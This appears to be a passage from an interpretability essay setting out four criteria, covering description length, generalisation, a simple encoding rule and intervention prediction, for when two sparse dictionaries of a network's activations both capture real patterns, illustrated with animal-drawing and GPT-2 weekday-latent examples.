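Two dictionaries both describe real patterns in the same network only if each meets four conditions. First, it must give a shorter description of the network's activations and what the network does next than a general-purpose code of equal accuracy, with the dictionary itself included in the length. Second, it must also work on text not used to train it. Third, a short rule must be enough to compute its latents from the activations. Fourth, it must help predict the effects of some interventions that would take much longer to describe with the other dictionary. Two dictionaries that meet these conditions describe different patterns unless a fixed rule converts each into the other without loss.

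In Bushnaq's model, a dictionary of the animals and a dictionary of the attributes could both capture real patterns, because each describes some circuits much more briefly than the other does. An analyst can choose which part of the network to study, but the network contains the same circuits regardless of that choice.

GPT-2's single weekday latent and the seven latents it splits into might both pass in the same way, if one later computation depends on what the days have in common and another depends on which day it is. We cannot tell from the activations alone, because both descriptions fit them to some degree.

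The imaginary network that draws animals uses only fifty variables in its later layers, and a dictionary of a thousand animals fails as a decomposition of it. The dictionary would still describe ordinary activations very briefly, because naming one animal takes 10 bits, while fifty coefficients at 7 bits each take 350. But it replaces every connection from a variable to the drawing with a thousand connections, one from each animal, without simplifying the rest of the computation. It also cannot predict how the network would draw a unicorn.
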